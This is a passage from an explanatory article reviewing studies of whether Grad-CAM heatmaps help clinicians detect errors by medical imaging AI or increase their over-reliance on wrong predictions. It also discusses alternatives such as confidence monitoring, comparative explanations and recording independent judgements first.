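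The table shows how often each measure ranked a correct finding above a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Site | Heat concentrated on the chest | Network's margin |
|---|---|---|
| training hospital | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| Stanford | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Hanoi | 61.8% | 68.5% |

The heatmaps were informative only in Hanoi, and even there they were less informative than the margin. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector tuned at the training hospital made the detector worse in Hanoi, because the relation between plausibility and correctness had reversed. Chapagai and colleagues also point out that a CAM cannot be independent evidence for the decision, because it only rearranges the class score.

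The study had no human readers, and a radiologist would look for heat on the specific lesion, not just on the chest. Changing hospitals also changes the scanners, patients and labels, so the result does not isolate the effect of a systematic error.

### Over-reliance in medical imaging

Studies with clinicians can measure over-reliance because they include wrong predictions. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a convolutional network that had done well on its test set but was right on only 12 of 21 hospital X-ray examinations of arms and hands. For each examination, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones gave a diagnosis from the X-ray alone, again after seeing the heatmap, and again after seeing the network's diagnosis and its confidence.

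| Cases | Group | X-ray alone | After the heatmap | After the network's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | everyone | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| with pathology | students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| with pathology | qualified | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |
| network wrong | students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| network wrong | qualified | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Heatmaps brought almost no overall gain and significantly reduced accuracy on cases with pathology. Students reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps and qualified radiographers after 14.3%. The poor result may have arisen because people saw the heatmap before the diagnosis and had to guess what it was evidence for. Each participant judged only three examinations, and 43% of participants used a phone, so the figures do not predict performance in a clinic.

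The main evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI advice, then with advice plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the advice by one category on a scale of how suspicious a finding is. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when radiologists saw altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they had already made a decision, they switched to the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

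Part of this benefit may come from how the researchers created the errors. They altered the advice after the network had produced it, so the heatmaps presumably still explained the original output, and a radiologist could notice that the heatmap and the advice did not match. When a network makes its own mistake, as with "Dog", the label and the heatmap come from the same computation and usually agree. The radiologists also saw the heatmaps only in the last of three readings of the same mammograms, so practice may have helped, though the readings were at least a month apart.

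This study, with six readers, is also small compared with one that found no benefit. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists and found that heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. However, people rather than a network had designed these explanations.

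*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians, 37 of which used heatmaps or similar methods. Clinicians often rated these explanations favorably, but the most rigorous studies found little or no improvement in diagnosis. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons judged 82.5% of brain scans correctly without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that explanations prompted were wrong. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

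Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested effects on safety, such as whether clinicians followed wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. Good ratings are therefore much better documented than protection against errors, as in the smart-camera experiment under strong blur.

The Radiological Society of North America describes a chest X-ray study in which physicians tended to trust an AI more quickly with "local" explanations, which mark a place in the image, than with "global" ones, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric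 Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* and found that half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across all the types of explanation tested.

People can also be misled by the areas an AI leaves unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study of AI prompts in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less at those cases. These prompts were not heatmaps, but the smart-camera participants also took unmarked areas as a sign of what to ignore. If blurring an image shifts the heat away from the fish, people may stop looking at the part of the image where the fish is.

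### Ways to reduce over-reliance

Some surgeons asked for information that heatmaps don't show. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, heatmaps had the lowest satisfaction score of the explanation types tested. One surgeon complained of knowing where the AI was looking but "not whether it's confident about its predictions". Chapagai and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring a deployed network by its confidence instead of its heatmaps. But high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, and the network in the worked example gives the wrong label a probability of 73%.

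Ud Din and colleagues found more promising results for explanations that make people compare alternatives, such as similar past cases or the evidence for and against a diagnosis. For the blurred fish, a camera could show sharp photographs of a man with a dog and a man with a fish, each with a blurred copy. The viewer could then see that the blurred copies look much the same and that the camera's blurred picture is not enough to tell which animal it shows.

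People could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which the mammography researchers suggest as part of a safer workflow. This is not enough by itself, because their radiologists still switched to wrong advice in a third of cases without heatmaps. But it creates a record of each switch, so a hospital can find out whether its heatmaps prevent errors or cause them.
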